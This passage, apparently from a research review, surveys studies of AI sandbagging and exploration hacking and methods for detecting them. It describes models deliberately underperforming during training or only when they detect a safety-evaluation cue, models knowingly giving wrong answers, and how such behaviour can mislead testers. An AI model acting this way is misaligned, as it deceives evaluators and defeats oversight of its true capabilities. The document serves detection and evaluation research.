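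Honest models improved too. One gained ten points on a science exam after training on one example. At tic-tac-toe, most of the models scored close to perfect, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the example's moves. An improvement after training is therefore good evidence of sandbagging only if it is much larger than an honest model's. Training not to refuse requests had no effect on the sandbagging models.

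Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained directly to underperform may differ from models that decide to do so. A model that reasons about its strategy might reveal it in writing, or might adapt to the investigation. The contest had too few models and only one blue team, so it doesn't give a reliable detection rate, but it shows that transcripts and prompts can mislead a well-equipped team.

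### Avoiding exploration in training

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could keep an ability hidden by never using it during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define the term as a model deliberately changing what it tries during training to influence the outcome.

Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to underperform on particular tasks, then rewarded good performance to see whether the models would recover. One task was writing fast programs for graphics chips. A version that was only instructed to underperform returned to normal within 100 training steps, while a version trained to underperform stayed well below its real ability for more than 500.

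In another experiment, the model underperformed only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. On programming tasks, it passed about 65% of tests without the sign and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the lower figure, although a version given less of the initial training recovered. During training that rewarded accuracy on a set of biology questions, the model became less accurate when the sign was present and more accurate when it was absent.

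Training on correct examples doesn't depend on exploration, because the model doesn't have to produce the right answer first. It restored the programming ability within about 100 steps and the biology answers within ten. A second language model that saw only the answers could also tell the resisting models from honest but weaker ones. Resistance was harder to sustain on tasks with partial credit, because different attempts earned different rewards, which gave the training something to reinforce.

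### Do models sandbag without being trained to?

Jang and colleagues also tested leading models that had not been trained to resist. When told only that they were in reinforcement learning, these models rarely engaged in exploration hacking. When the prompt also gave them a motive and a strategy, essentially instructing them to fail, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

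A more realistic experiment gave 12 models a neutral prompt and left information about the training in files they could read. A judging model classified 17.9% of the attempts as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. With 240 attempts in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

Jang and colleagues conclude that current models do not do this spontaneously. The 17.9% is hard to reconcile with that conclusion unless the files count as encouragement, which is reasonable because the researchers wrote them to suggest that a high score would have consequences. Many of the models also reasoned about the training but did not then underperform. The experiment shows that a model may act on information it comes across, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary tests, where no one has left such files.

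### Refusals

A model can also find nothing because it refuses to look, as two agents did in the Stanford penetration test, where they scored zero. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who asked the public version of Astra to attack a network might therefore get no results, although the same model broke into Zero Energy with its safeguards off.

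Testers can easily count open refusals, but a model can also refuse by giving a wrong answer. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, some models with little information about their training knowingly answered biology questions incorrectly to avoid revealing something harmful. In their reasoning, they cited safety and did not mention avoiding changes to themselves. Their answers look like ignorance to someone who can't see that reasoning. In a security audit, a model could similarly report a minor bug and leave out a dangerous one beside it.

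### Can sandbagging explain the missed exploits?

Sandbagging is most plausible when a model recognises a test and has a reason to look weak or harmless. Claude Mythos 5.2 may be a partial example, since it often suspected it was being evaluated and rarely left its sandbox. Some models may also have left planted exploits alone because they thought the exploits were a test of honesty. But a model that prefers not to cheat would also leave them alone, without hiding anything.

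Sandbagging is an unlikely explanation when a model misses an exploit that would have earned it a score it was trying to get. Both CAISI and Zheng and colleagues recorded agents trying to cheat in ways that could not work. A model hiding its ability or willingness to cheat would be unlikely to make obvious attempts that fail. It could fail deliberately to hide a better method, but it would lose the reward and reveal that it was willing to cheat.

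Misses that models share are also hard to explain as sandbagging. Eight models all missed the same 23 flaws in code changes, which is what one would expect if those flaws are hard to recognise. Sandbagging would require all eight to hide the same 23. KataGo is the clearest case, because it has no concept of a test and its training rewarded only winning, yet it still lost to the ring attack.

Elicitation gaps explain more of the evidence. For example, the agents failed at every smart-contract theft, but an older model with better tools had often succeeded at similar ones. Agents that ended an audit after one find, or ran out of time on a long attack, might also do much better in a different setup. However, KataGo still failed with extra search, so not every miss comes from too little search.

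### How to tell the explanations apart

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging, or performing below one's ability, is hard to detect because the tester may not know what that ability is. A single low score can't show whether a model is sandbagging, but changing the test and seeing how the score responds can narrow the possible explanations.

The easiest change is to give the model a larger token budget. If it keeps finding more flaws with more tokens, the earlier test was too short. Testers can then give hints to learn which part of the task is difficult. Hints improved results in EVMbench and for ARTEMIS, which suggests that the agents could exploit some flaws they had failed to recognise. Improvement after a hint is weaker evidence against sandbagging, because a model that is hiding an ability may stop hiding it once it is obvious that the tester knows about the flaw.

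Another test is to use reinforcement learning to train a model to find planted exploits. If it quickly starts finding more of them, it probably already had the ability and needed an incentive to use it. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, or it may be deliberately avoiding exploration, which is called exploration hacking. The tester can then train it on a few correct examples. A sudden improvement would fit exploration hacking, but it would also fit an honest model that had found exploits too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. To separate these cases, the tester should use examples that don't reveal the exploits in the final test, and give an honest model of similar ability the same training for comparison.

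Wrong answers can also be evidence of knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to detect people who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who is guessing should get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of ten or lower less than once in a thousand tests, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

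A tester could adapt this to exploits by showing a model 100 pieces of code with a flaw and 100 without, and asking which are secure. A model that can't tell them apart should call about the same share of each group secure. If it calls 80 of the flawed pieces secure but only 50 of the sound ones, it can tell them apart and is giving the wrong answer. The two groups would have to look alike in every other way, since neater code in the flawed group might fool an honest model.

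A sandbagging model won't necessarily score below chance. When *Below-Chance Blindness* instructed small models to underperform, they tended to favour particular answer positions regardless of the question, which brings their scores close to chance. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging, although a score far below chance is strong evidence of it.
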